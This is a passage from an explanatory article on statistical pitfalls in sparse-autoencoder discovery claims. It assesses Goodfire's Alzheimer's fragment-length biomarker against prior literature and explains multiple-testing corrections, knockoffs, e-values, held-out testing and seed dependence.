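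5. It fitted a logistic regression to those 11 and tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA.

Goodfire measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen control. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For comparison, the team applied the same selection procedure to methylation statistics and to estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

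| Predictors | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

These intervals are wide because the test included only 25 people. If there were 12 patients and 13 controls, they would form 156 patient-control pairs, and the length model would have ranked about 122 of them correctly and the methylation model about 86. If we treat the two results as independent, the difference of 0.23 has a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.55. Both models scored the same people, so a paired comparison might narrow the interval, but the evidence that length beats methylation is still weak. Choosing 11 predictors from 2,478 using data from 81 people also calls for the corrections covered in the next section.

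The final classifier did no better than chance on a Parkinson's dataset (0.51, interval 0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire suggests the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's rather than common to neurodegenerative diseases. That is plausible, but a classifier that had learned some quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on the Parkinson's data.

### What was on record before January 2026

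Goodfire says that nobody had previously applied fragmentomics to Alzheimer's systematically. It also makes the stronger claim that the existing literature tied Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

Fragmentomics was already a large field in cancer research. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, trace the term to a 2012 patent based on the observation that cancer patients have shorter DNA fragments. They credit Cristiano and colleagues (2019), whom Goodfire also cites, with the first demonstration across several cancers. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomics in cancer* (October 2025) reviews links between fragmentation and many aspects of cancer biology.

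Researchers had also studied blood DNA outside cancer. Teo, Capri and colleagues (2018), in *Cell‐free DNA as a biomarker of aging*, found that the nucleosome patterns visible in blood DNA change with age. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* covers stroke, a disease of the brain's blood supply, and describes fragment length as already known to vary with several diseases.

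At least one researcher had proposed something similar for Alzheimer's. From September 2019 to August 2022, the US National Institutes of Health funded a fellowship project to sequence cell-free DNA from Alzheimer's patients. The project used stored plasma from a long-running study of ageing in Baltimore to look for nucleosome patterns that mark the stage of the disease. Nucleosome patterns and fragment lengths come from the same data, because both depend on where enzymes cut the DNA. But a grant shows only that someone had the idea and the funding. A reviewer should ask the grant holder what came of the project, since it could have produced a positive or negative result, or the researcher could have changed jobs before getting one.

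Goodfire's stronger statement is incorrect. Stancheva, Toncheva and Karachanak-Yankova wrote in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* (August 2025) that Alzheimer's patients and healthy controls have similar amounts of cell-free DNA but notably different fragmentation. Three weeks later, Liu and colleagues reported that patients had less DNA at the peaks near 166 and 500 base pairs, which correspond to one and three nucleosomes (p < 0.05 for both).

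Both reviews cite the same conference abstract, published in 2020 in a supplement to the journal *Alzheimer's & Dementia*, so there is only one exploratory study behind them. That study still contradicts the statement that nobody had linked the disease to fragment length.

A paper that shares several authors with that abstract complicates the picture. Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease*, compared 35 patients with 35 healthy controls in April 2025. The median fragment length was 167 base pairs in patients and 165 in controls, with a p-value of 0.451. (Some of the shared authors are easy to miss, because the reference lists shorten Spanish double surnames differently. Blanca Acha in the 2025 paper appears to be the "Santamaria B.A." of the abstract.)

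The 2025 result doesn't refute the earlier one, because a peak can shrink without moving the median and a study of 70 people can easily miss a small difference. Fragment lengths for the middle half of patients ranged from 158 to 185 base pairs, compared with 159 to 171 for controls, so patients may have varied more. Macías and colleagues were studying methylation and measured length mainly to check sample quality. In that check, they also found stray DNA outside the expected size range, which made up 55% of the DNA in patients and 42% in controls (p = 0.07). That much contamination could distort a study of fragmentation.

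Goodfire's weaker statement holds up better. One source it cites, *The Potential of cfDNA as Biomarker* (Aydın, Özdemir and Adıgüzel, 2025), describes research on neurodegenerative diseases as focused mainly on the amount of cell-free DNA and its methylation. It mentions that fragmentation patterns may help show where the DNA came from, but the Alzheimer's studies it discusses are about amounts, methylation and genetic variants. One abstract and a quality check are not systematic exploration either.

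The work at Johns Hopkins University is harder to place. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (Annapragada et al., 2026) was published on 4 March 2026, five weeks after Goodfire's announcement. It covers DNA fragmentation in 1,576 people, some of them with neurodegenerative conditions. The university's press release, *AI-Based Liquid Biopsy May Detect Liver Fibrosis, Cirrhosis and Chronic Disease Signals* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2026), reports signals associated with neurodegenerative disease but too few people to build a classifier for it. It traces the project to an observation in a 2023 liver cancer study. The paper came too late to count as earlier knowledge, but a study of that size must have been well under way before January.

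A record in the European Genome-phenome Archive, a repository for genetic data, goes further. Its abstract, under the title *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, reports that fragmentation analyses detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 people. The record's other cohorts, of 570 and 231 people, almost exactly match two in the Hopkins paper, so the work probably comes from the same group. But the record has no date or linked publication. The archive's record for the Hopkins liver data, *Validation of cfDNA fragmentome analyses for early detection of liver cancer*, links to the March paper. Its lower serial numbers suggest that the researchers registered the Alzheimer's data later, but they don't show whether this was before 28 January. A reviewer should get the registration date from the archive before using the record for or against Goodfire.

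### How much of it was new

With the record in hand, each version of the claim gets its own verdict.

| Version of the claim | Status on 28 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fragment lengths in blood can reveal disease | Known, mainly from cancer |
| Fragment lengths differ between Alzheimer's patients and controls | Reported in a 2020 abstract, though Macías and colleagues found no difference in medians |
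| Fragment lengths in selected regions can detect Alzheimer's in a second cohort | Apparently new, unless the undated archive record is older |
| Pleiades relies mostly on fragment length to detect Alzheimer's | New |

The phrase "novel class" in Goodfire's title suggests the first or second row, where the claim is weakest. A more accurate title would say that fragment length, which one small study had already linked to Alzheimer's, showed promise in a small test on a second cohort.

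Fragment length wasn't new to the analysts either. They had named it as a candidate by training a probe for it, although they didn't expect it to dominate. That is a weaker kind of "unknown" than Peng and colleagues had in mind, where the researcher can't specify the answer. Goodfire is more careful in the discussion than in the title, calling the contribution "hypothesis triage", meaning that the model's internals helped the team decide which hypothesis to pursue first.

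Triage is most valuable when each test takes a lot of time or money. Here, once the blood had been sequenced, each test took little work. Anyone who had listed fragment length, methylation and cell type as candidates could have fitted a logistic regression for each without looking inside Pleiades, as Goodfire's final comparison does. The SAE deserves little credit for the link if the team would have tried all three anyway, but a good deal if it would have tried only methylation. The team writes that it expected methylation to dominate, but it wrote this after seeing the result. An analysis plan written before the SAE was trained would be much better evidence.

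The best argument in Goodfire's favour is that specialists had known the relevant findings for years and apparently did little with them. Two reviews in 2025 still relied on a five-year-old abstract for fragmentation in Alzheimer's, while work on methylation had advanced. Stancheva and colleagues describe a methylation study that identified every patient with the disease. Given results like that, many specialists would probably have expected methylation to work better, so Goodfire's finding may have been unexpected even though it wasn't entirely new. Macías and colleagues provide some outside support for the weak methylation result on OPTIMA, as they found no single methylation site that differed significantly after correction for multiple testing. But the weak result could also mean that Goodfire's methylation model was worse than the published ones.

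The Hopkins project makes it less likely that the SAE brought the discovery forward by a long time. The Hopkins group moved into neurodegenerative disease from cancer research, apparently without an SAE. Suppose there was an even chance that this group or someone else would publish a fragment-based test for Alzheimer's within a year. The SAE's credit, meaning how much it raised the chance of having such a test by the one-year mark, is then at most 50 percentage points. If the rate of discovery without the SAE is constant, the expected time saved is at most about 17 months. Both figures could be lower because Goodfire's own team might have tried fragment length without the SAE.

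### Does the concept add anything to what people know?

A search of the record can't find knowledge that no one wrote down, and it can miss that a concept is an old variable under a new name. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) dealt with both problems in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, a study of how judges in a North Carolina county decided whom to jail before trial.

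They trained a model to predict the decision from the defendant's mug shot alone. The face accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. To find out what the model was using, they generated pairs of synthetic faces that differed in predicted risk, showed them to people, and asked what had changed. The first answer was how well-groomed the person looked. They repeated the procedure to find a feature other than grooming and got "heavy-faced", meaning a wider or puffier face. Judges were less likely to jail defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced.

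Grooming might simply have stood in for race, age or an impression that psychologists had already studied, such as trustworthiness. People might also have known about it without being able to put it into words. So the researchers had people rate real mug shots for the new concept, and had people guess from mug shots which defendants the judge had jailed. The check then amounts to a regression:

$$y = \alpha + \beta c + \boldsymbol{\gamma}^{\top}\mathbf{k} + \delta g + \varepsilon$$

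Here y is the judge's decision, c is the rating on the new concept, **k** holds the known variables, g is people's guess and ε is the error. If β is clearly different from zero, the concept predicts something that the known variables and the guesses don't. You get the same β by predicting c from **k** and g, then using the residual, the part of c left over, to predict y. Both new concepts passed this test. Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked people who work in criminal justice, and concluded that these experts didn't already know about the concepts.

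Using guesses is clever because a person may react to grooming when guessing, even if they can't name it as a factor. This means g captures some of what people know without realising it. Hindsight also can't inflate the guesses, because the guessers haven't seen the outcome.

A small example shows what the test does. With one guess variable, no other controls and everything in standard units, the coefficient is

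$$\beta = \frac{r_{yc} - r_{yg}\,r_{cg}}{1 - r_{cg}^2}$$

where each r is a correlation. Suppose a new concept correlates 0.30 with the outcome, guesses correlate 0.25 with the outcome, and the concept and the guesses correlate 0.60 with each other. Then β is 0.23, so most of the concept's predictive power is its own. If the guesses instead correlate 0.33 with the outcome and 0.90 with the concept, β drops to 0.02. The concept still predicts the outcome just as well when used alone, but people were already using nearly all of it.

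A concept can pass the test more easily when the guesses are noisy. Suppose that what people know correlates 0.4 with the outcome and 0.7 with the new concept, and that the concept adds nothing to that knowledge, so the correct β is zero. If only a quarter of the variation in a single guess reflects that knowledge, the regression gives a β of 0.24, and the concept looks new. Averaging ten independent guesses per case lowers β to 0.10, and averaging fifty lowers it to 0.03. A team that reports a residual test should therefore collect many guesses and report how well they agree.

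Guesses are not much use in the Alzheimer's case, because no doctor has intuitions about fragment lengths in 354 regions of the genome, but known variables matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which the share of short fragments rose within 30 minutes of a meal, so a difference in when patients and controls last ate could look like a sign of disease. They also warn that collection tubes and processing delays can change the measured lengths, although *The effect of pre-analytical and physiological variables on cell-free DNA fragmentation* reports that neither the stabilising tube used nor the processing time affected fragment size. Age may also matter. The Oxford patients and controls were similar in age, but the OPTIMA cohort differed from them in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis.

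Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might predict the diagnosis through confounders like these. It reduced this risk by ranking regions within each person, which removes any shift that affects all regions equally. A residual test would go further by checking whether the length score still predicts Alzheimer's after accounting for age, time since the last meal and the amount of stray DNA. For medical use, the test should also account for the protein markers that doctors can already measure in blood. Goodfire describes the full Pleiades classifier as about as accurate as the leading protein markers, so fragment length might add little to them. Twenty-five people are far too few to find out, but Goodfire says validation in larger cohorts is under way.

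The result of a residual test depends on which known variables it includes, and a literature search can turn up some that the team missed. Here, the 2020 abstract provides one, the height of the 166-base-pair peak. If Goodfire's 11 predictors add no predictive power beyond that height, the new biomarker is the old one measured in more places.

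## Correcting for a search through thousands of features

A search of the record may find no earlier report of a link because the link doesn't exist. Goodfire picked its 11 predictors from 2,478 candidates, and a search through an SAE often starts with many more. In an SAE with 32,768 features, a common size, some will correlate with almost any outcome by chance.

Suppose a team tests each of 32,768 features for a link with clicks and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if the feature has nothing to do with clicks. If no feature is related to clicks, about 1,638 will still pass. Now suppose 100 features are related and each has an 80% chance of passing (80% power). The team gets 80 real hits and about 1,633 false ones, so 95% of its hits are false. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives a similar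 example with about 10,000 concepts, of which 100 are real. Even if all 100 pass, 83% of the 595 hits are false.

Reading the hits won't reliably separate them, because a false hit comes with a label and example texts just as a real one does.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 32,768, or about 1.5 in a million. The chance of even one false hit is then at most 5%, no matter how the features are correlated.

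After the correction, a real feature that had an 80% chance of passing at 0.05 has only a 2% chance, and the team would need about four times as much data to get back to 80%. Without more data, such a feature passes only if it happens to look at least 1.7 times as strong as it is, so the team will exaggerate the effects it reports.

A team that can tolerate a few mistakes may prefer to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among all findings reported. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this as follows:

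1. Choose a target rate q, such as 10%.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the i-th smallest with its own cutoff, i × q / m.
4. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its cutoff.
5. Report that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value, including any that missed their own cutoffs.

With 32,768 features and a 10% target, the cutoff is about 3 in a million for the smallest p-value and 153 in a million for the 50th. If 50 features have p-values below 153 in a million, we would expect about five of that size by chance alone, which is 10% of 50.

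The table shows what each rule would return on average in the example, assuming independent features and 100 equally strong real ones.

| Rule | Typical p-value cutoff | Real features found | False hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 80 | 1,633 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 0.000028 | 8 | 1 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.0000015 | 2 | 0.05 |

Benjamini-Hochberg finds four times as many real features as Bonferroni but still misses 92 of them, so a search that finds almost nothing is weak evidence of what the dictionary contains. Some SAE researchers already use Benjamini-Hochberg. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), an analysis of 3.9 million features in six models, applies it when testing whether removing a feature changes a model's output.

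The 10% guarantee requires features to be independent or positively related in a particular way, and SAE features may be neither. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence, but with 32,768 features it makes every cutoff about 11 times stricter. The FDR is also an average over repeated studies. When features are correlated, false hits tend to occur together, so one study may have none while another has mostly false hits.

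### Knockoffs

Another method compares each feature with a knockoff, a synthetic copy that correlates with the other features as the original does. The researcher generates the knockoffs without looking at the outcome. If a feature predicts the outcome no better than its knockoff, the researcher has little reason to report it.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tried this on a 32,768-feature SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The outcome was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

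1. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences through the model and kept the 512 features with the highest average activity.
2. A random generator produced a knockoff for each feature, using a normal distribution with matching correlations.
3. A single logistic regression then predicted sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients towards zero.
4. Each feature's score was the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's, $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$.
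5. Enkhbayar selected the features whose scores reached a threshold τ.

An unrelated feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are luck. The threshold is the smallest t that keeps this estimate below the target:

$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

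Here $N_+(t)$ is the number of features that score t or higher, $N_-(t)$ is the number that score −t or lower, and q is the target rate.

With a target of 10%, τ was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, because a twelfth would have raised the estimate to 13/129, just over 10%.

Some of the features that Enkhbayar classes as noise or spurious seem to carry information about sentiment. The study concludes that about 25% of the features examined carry such information and the other 75% do not, but a feature can fail to pass because there is too little evidence for it. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were not. If unrelated features split evenly, there are at most about 360 of them, which leaves at least 152 related ones. The selected set probably contains about 117 related features, after subtracting the 12 expected to pass by luck.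 So roughly 35 or more related features seem to have missed the threshold.

Knockoffs also count a feature as unrelated if it adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are in the regression. Two features that both respond to the word "terrible" can make each other redundant even though each predicts sentiment well. Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading, but unrelated features get such scores by chance, and the method depends on this.

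The initial cut matters even more for discovery claims. It kept 1.6% of the dictionary, so the study provides no evidence about the other 32,256 features. Enkhbayar chose features by activity without using the sentiment labels, so the choice didn't bias the test. But it favours features active on most texts, such as the top-scoring one, which was active on 74% of sentences. A specific and unfamiliar concept is more likely to correspond to a rarely active feature. Enkhbayar made the cut because estimating the correlations reliably requires more sentences than features, and acknowledges that it may miss rare but important features.

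The 10% target is also only approximate. The guarantee assumes that the knockoffs match the features' whole distribution, but the knockoffs were drawn from a normal distribution, which produces negative values, while SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also used a single random seed, and another set of knockoffs could select somewhat different features. A good follow-up would repeat the draw many times. It would also test the selected features on new sentences, since the study reports accuracy (77.4%) only on its training data.

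### More features than texts

Social scientists often have a few hundred survey answers and tens of thousands of features. Carlson's method is meant for this situation and doesn't require cutting the dictionary down first. In an experiment where some participants read a piece of information and others don't, it works like this:

1. Take an SAE that someone trained on other text, so that its dictionary can't have adapted to these answers.
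2. Mark each feature as present or absent in each answer.
3. For each feature, calculate the difference between the two groups in how often it is present.
4. Estimate how large the differences get by chance. To do this, multiply each answer's deviations from the average by a random number, add them up, and repeat many times.
5. Report the features whose differences exceed the 95th percentile of the k-th largest chance difference. If there are at least k of them, recalculate the cutoff with the remaining features and continue.
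6. Have a language model label the reported features, and test the labels on answers it hasn't seen.

The fourth step uses the same random number for every feature of an answer, so features that tend to appear together stay correlated in the simulation. The cutoff therefore reflects the actual correlations, whereas Benjamini and Yekutieli's variant sets a cutoff strict enough for the worst case.

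The method limits the chance of k or more false findings to about 5% in large samples. With k = 10, a list of 100 features probably contains at most nine false ones. But a list of nine could be entirely false without breaking the guarantee, so the team has to report k along with the list. The mathematics only works for small k. To check whether k is small enough, Carlson proposes randomly reassigning participants to the two groups in the data, so that every finding is false, and running the method with increasing values of k. If it suddenly returns far more findings than k, then k is too large.

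### Looking at results while they come in

Most p-values are valid only if the researcher fixed the amount of data in advance. In practice, people check an interpretability experiment after 100 prompts, check again after 500, and stop when the result looks convincing. If they check an unrelated feature at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, they will get a false hit about 14% of the time.

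In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) gives confidence intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results. Suppose they are estimating an average score between 0 and 1, such as how much of a model's normal behaviour returns after they restore one component. After 1,000 interventions, the simplest conventional 95% interval is ±0.043, and the simplest one that allows constant checking is ±0.095. More refined intervals, which are narrower when scores vary little, reduced the number of interventions needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

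The refined intervals use the idea of betting, which also leads to an alternative to p-values. An e-value is the balance of someone who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a feature has no effect. If the claim is true, the balance averages at most $1 at any stopping point, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 5%. New evidence multiplies the balance. The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg, called eBH, sorts K features by e-value and reports the top k, for the largest k that satisfies

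$$\frac{k \cdot E_{(k)}}{K} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where $E_{(k)}$ is the k-th largest e-value and α is the target FDR. Unlike the original, it works however the features depend on each other.

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera applied eBH to GPT-2 small. The model's task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other by naming the recipient. Khera ran the model with and without each of 89 candidate features and updated the feature's e-value from the difference. Six features passed at a target of 5%, so each had an e-value of at least 297. On synthetic data with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs.

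Gaussian knockoffs found nothing on the same GPT-2 data, but the comparison may be unfair. With a 5% target, the threshold formula Enkhbayar used must select at least 20 features or none, because 1 divided by the number selected must be at most 0.05. If Khera used that formula and only six features mattered, knockoffs were very unlikely to select any. The two methods also test different things, since removing a feature shows whether the model needs it and knockoffs show whether it predicts an outcome.

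### Testing on held-out data

All these corrections need a count of the tests, but much of a search is hard to count. A researcher reads some labels, drops the dull ones, tries another cutoff and looks again. The team can avoid this problem by setting some data aside before the search and using it only once. If the team carries 20 features forward, it only has to correct for 20 tests on the held-out data, so the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

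But splitting the data doesn't make weak links easier to find. Suppose the team in the headline example uses half its data to choose the 20 strongest features. About six of them will be real, and the held-out half will confirm about one, compared with the two found by using Bonferroni on all the data. Splitting is useful because the held-out half gives an effect size that the search hasn't inflated, and the team can use it to test the label as well as the feature. Testing a simpler method on the same held-out data also helps. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares selected features with a probe on the model's full activations.

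Resampling the training data, as Goodfire did, is a weaker safeguard. It removes predictors that depend on one or two people, but all the resamples come from the same 81 people, so a chance pattern across the whole group can appear in nearly every resample. The test on the OPTIMA cohort is better evidence because Goodfire didn't use those 25 people to choose the predictors, so the result needs no correction for the 2,478 candidates. But it supports the 11 predictors only as a set, so some of them could still be useless.

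Held-out testing matters even more when language models do the searching. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as a tendency to draw orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. Without correction, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. The researchers then spent half of each method's queries on the search and half on fresh tests, and applied eBH. This lowered the FDR to about the 10% target, but they lost 36% of the true discoveries on average.

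Part of that loss comes from having to set the number of hypotheses in advance. A team that allows for 1,000 but tests only 200 needs five times as much evidence for each as if it had allowed for 200. Madras and colleagues found a way to use the actual count by limiting the test results available to the search. The search gets only a rough range for each hypothesis's evidence, and testing of a hypothesis must stop once the evidence reaches a preset level or after a preset number of rounds. In their experiments, this method made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

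### One effect, many features

More data can make a list of findings worse. If headlines phrased as questions get more clicks, a feature for question marks will pass the test, but so may features for "why", puzzles and advice columns, because each is a little more active on questions. All of these features really are linked with clicks, so they aren't false positives in the statistical sense, and with enough data they will pass any correction.

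Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, prove that even with a Bonferroni correction, the chance of reporting every feature that picks up some of the effect approaches 100% as the sample grows. This is because a feature's test statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, while the Bonferroni cutoff stays fixed. Suppose a treatment shifts one feature by a full standard deviation, and another feature picks up 10% of that shift. With 32,768 features and two equal groups, the second feature passes Bonferroni half the time at about 9,300 texts and nearly always at twice that number. A feature that picks up only 1% of the shift passes half the time at about 925,000 texts.

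Their solution is to find one effect at a time. They select the feature with the largest significant effect, compare texts only with others that have a similar value of that feature, and retest the remaining features. They repeat this until nothing significant remains. In a test on photographs of faces with two known effects, ordinary tests found both as the sample grew but also returned many related features, while the recursive method kept the list short. When the researchers gave each method the correct number of effects, the ordinary tests usually picked two features related to the first effect and missed the second. A weak but important effect, such as a drug's rare side effect, could be missed in the same way.

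They also applied the method to 44 videos from an experiment in which biologists exposed ants to a treatment or a control substance. It returned two of 4,608 features. One responded to grooming, and the other to a black mark in the background that appeared only in videos from one of the two groups. The mark exposed a flaw in the experiment but had nothing to do with ants. The researchers didn't correct for the number of features because the sample was so small, so the best evidence for the grooming result is that earlier studies, in which people had annotated the videos by hand, had already found it.

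A reviewer should count distinct effects, not features, and treat 20 features with overlapping labels as one finding until someone shows they are separate. The reviewer can ask the team to retest each feature while holding the strongest one fixed.

### What kind of link has the test confirmed?

A link between a feature and an outcome can pass every correction and still mislead. Mentions of national parks help predict a US politician's party, but Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, cite earlier work that attributes this to the uneven distribution of public land between states. Links can also cancel out across topics, so if questions in headlines help health stories and hurt political ones, a test on all headlines together may find nothing.

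Xu and colleagues handle the national-parks problem by subtracting each group's average before selecting features and by giving small groups more weight. In synthetic data where the relevant topics were rare, this scored 0.53 out of 1 for recovering known differences, compared with 0.23 for ordinary selection. This method assumes that a link has the same direction in every group. In synthetic data where links reversed between two periods, only a method that let each feature's effect vary by period found them. But every extra group adds tests, and checking all 32,768 features for a different effect in each of ten topics adds 327,680 tests.

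Claims about a model's own behaviour need another kind of evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature may predict sentiment, help steer it, or play a part in the model's own judgement of sentiment, and that each of these claims needs a different test.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores based on how a feature varies with an output generally can't determine what happens when someone changes the feature. If two models' activations never vary in some direction on ordinary prompts, the models could give the same answers to all those prompts and still react in opposite ways when a researcher pushes their activations in that direction. Correlations, rank tests and probes use only data from the ordinary prompts, so they would give both models the same scores.

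Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters on four language models and 11 tasks, using 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them. One of their selection methods included Benjamini-Hochberg, so its features had already passed a correction for multiple testing. For those features, the estimated effect of a small push was typically 3% to 5% of what a linear probe predicted. When they removed single features, gradients (which measure how the output responds to small internal changes) correctly predicted the direction of the effect 91% to 97% of the time, and probes did so 17% to 35% of the time. The probes scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the probes read only the final token, where many of the features are never active.

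A test that rejects every fake feature can still accept real features that lack causal support. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes SAEs trained on 60% of a dataset, with 20% used for interpreting features and 20% for testing them. The researchers matched each feature to the next word that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and required that word to be more than four times as common as usual. All 16 fake features failed. The researchers then removed the most strongly matched real features from the model one at a time. For 45% of them, removal hurt the prediction of the matched word significantly more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The matching was therefore informative, but more than half of the matched features tested did not show this effect. Some may have had effects too small for the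 test to detect.

Whether a finding has to be tested by intervening on the model depends on what it claims. A claim about which headlines get clicks needs good data on headlines but no intervention, because clicks happen outside the model. A claim that a feature makes a model misbehave does need an intervention, which is why OpenAI tested its persona features by adding and subtracting their directions in the model's activations.

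### Choosing the interesting ones

Once a team has a list of features that remain significant after correction, it usually reads their labels and puts the most striking ones in the abstract. A false discovery rate of 10% applies to the whole list and may not hold for the features in the abstract.

Suppose the list has 100 features, ten of which are false positives. Those ten are roughly a random draw from the dictionary, so their labels will often have no obvious connection with clicks. Suppose also that 30% of the dictionary's labels would be surprising as predictors of clicks, but only 5% of the real predictors are surprising. The list then contains three surprising false positives and four or five surprising real predictors. About 40% of the surprising findings are false, compared with 8% of the others.

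The team could avoid this by choosing the striking features on one part of the data and testing them on another. Another option is the extension of eBH in *Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure* (2026), which lets researchers look at the data and then report any set of features that meets the procedure's condition, without losing the FDR guarantee. But the features in the team's abstract have to meet the condition as a set, without counting stronger features that the team left out.

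Even if every link is real, the most striking of many will look surprising because it was picked for being striking. If the surprisingness of labels follows a bell curve, the most surprising of 20 will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, the most surprising of 1,000 about 3.2, and the most surprising of 32,768 about 4.1. Part of that surprise also reflects one reader's taste. Suppose one person picks the most surprising of Enkhbayar's 129 selected features, and two people's ratings correlate at 0.5. The first person will rate that feature about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, but a second person would rate it only about 1.3 above.

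A reader can correct for the search only if the team reports how many features it searched. The useful numbers are the size of the dictionary, the number of features that were active in the data, tested, passed and included in the paper, and the number of labels someone read. Enkhbayar's study reports most of these: 32,768 features in the dictionary, 512 tested, 129 selected and ten listed as top discoveries. The count should also include any other dictionaries and labelling methods the team tried, and it is more credible if the team registered its rules beforehand.

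None of these tests measures whether a link is new. Strict corrections may favour familiar links, because the strongest links pass them, and people are most likely to have noticed those already. Biologists already knew that the treatment affected the ants' grooming, and five of the six features that passed Khera's test had published interpretations that fit the task.

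## Choices that shape what a feature seems to mean

Corrections for multiple testing adjust for the number of features in one dictionary, but not for the team's choices about which dictionary to train, how to rank its features and which labels to use when interpreting them. The team could reasonably have chosen differently at most of these steps, and some of the alternatives would have led to a different announcement. Methodologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom.

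### Ten choices, 59,049 analyses

The table lists ten choices a team makes in going from a model's activations to a claim about headlines. For each choice, it gives three options that few reviewers would object to.

| Choice | Three reasonable options |
|---|---|
| Model layer | A third, half or two-thirds of the way through |
| Dictionary width | 16,384, 32,768 or 131,072 features |
| Sparsity | 32, 64 or 128 active features per input |
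| Random seed | Any three numbers |
| Training data | Web text, news articles or the headlines themselves |
| Scoring rule | Correlation with clicks, difference in averages, or weight in a regression |
| Cut-off | Top 20, top 100, or all that pass a correction |
| Examples shown to the labeller | The strongest ten, a spread of strengths, or the strongest ten plus near misses |
| Labelling prompt | Asks for a topic, a writing style, or anything the texts share |
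| Wording of the label | The first answer, the best-scoring of several, or a person's edit |

Ten choices with three options each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 analyses. If every analysis tests the same link and the link doesn't exist, on average 5% of them, or 2,952, will still give a p-value below 0.05. The chance that at least one does is harder to work out, because many of the analyses nearly duplicate each other. If they amount to only 20 independent analyses, that chance is 64%.

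Published work contains many choices of this kind. For example, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gave small language models artificial quirks and checked whether SAE features would reveal them. It ranked features both by activation and by how much the activation had risen during finetuning, and kept the top 150 on each list. It took the labels from a public library, using the first when a feature had several. These choices were sensible, and the paper reported them, but another team could have kept 50 features and used the last label without anyone objecting.

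### Same data, different seed

An SAE's training starts from random numbers set by the seed. Nobody has a scientific reason to prefer one seed to another, so a finding shouldn't depend on the choice of seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then matched the features of the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder and once by decoder. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features met this standard. For an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained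 nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Features that more dictionaries shared had better-scoring labels on average, but a feature can have a good label without being shared. One feature with no counterpart in the other dictionary responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72 for the two dictionaries. A team that had used the other seed would not have found this feature.

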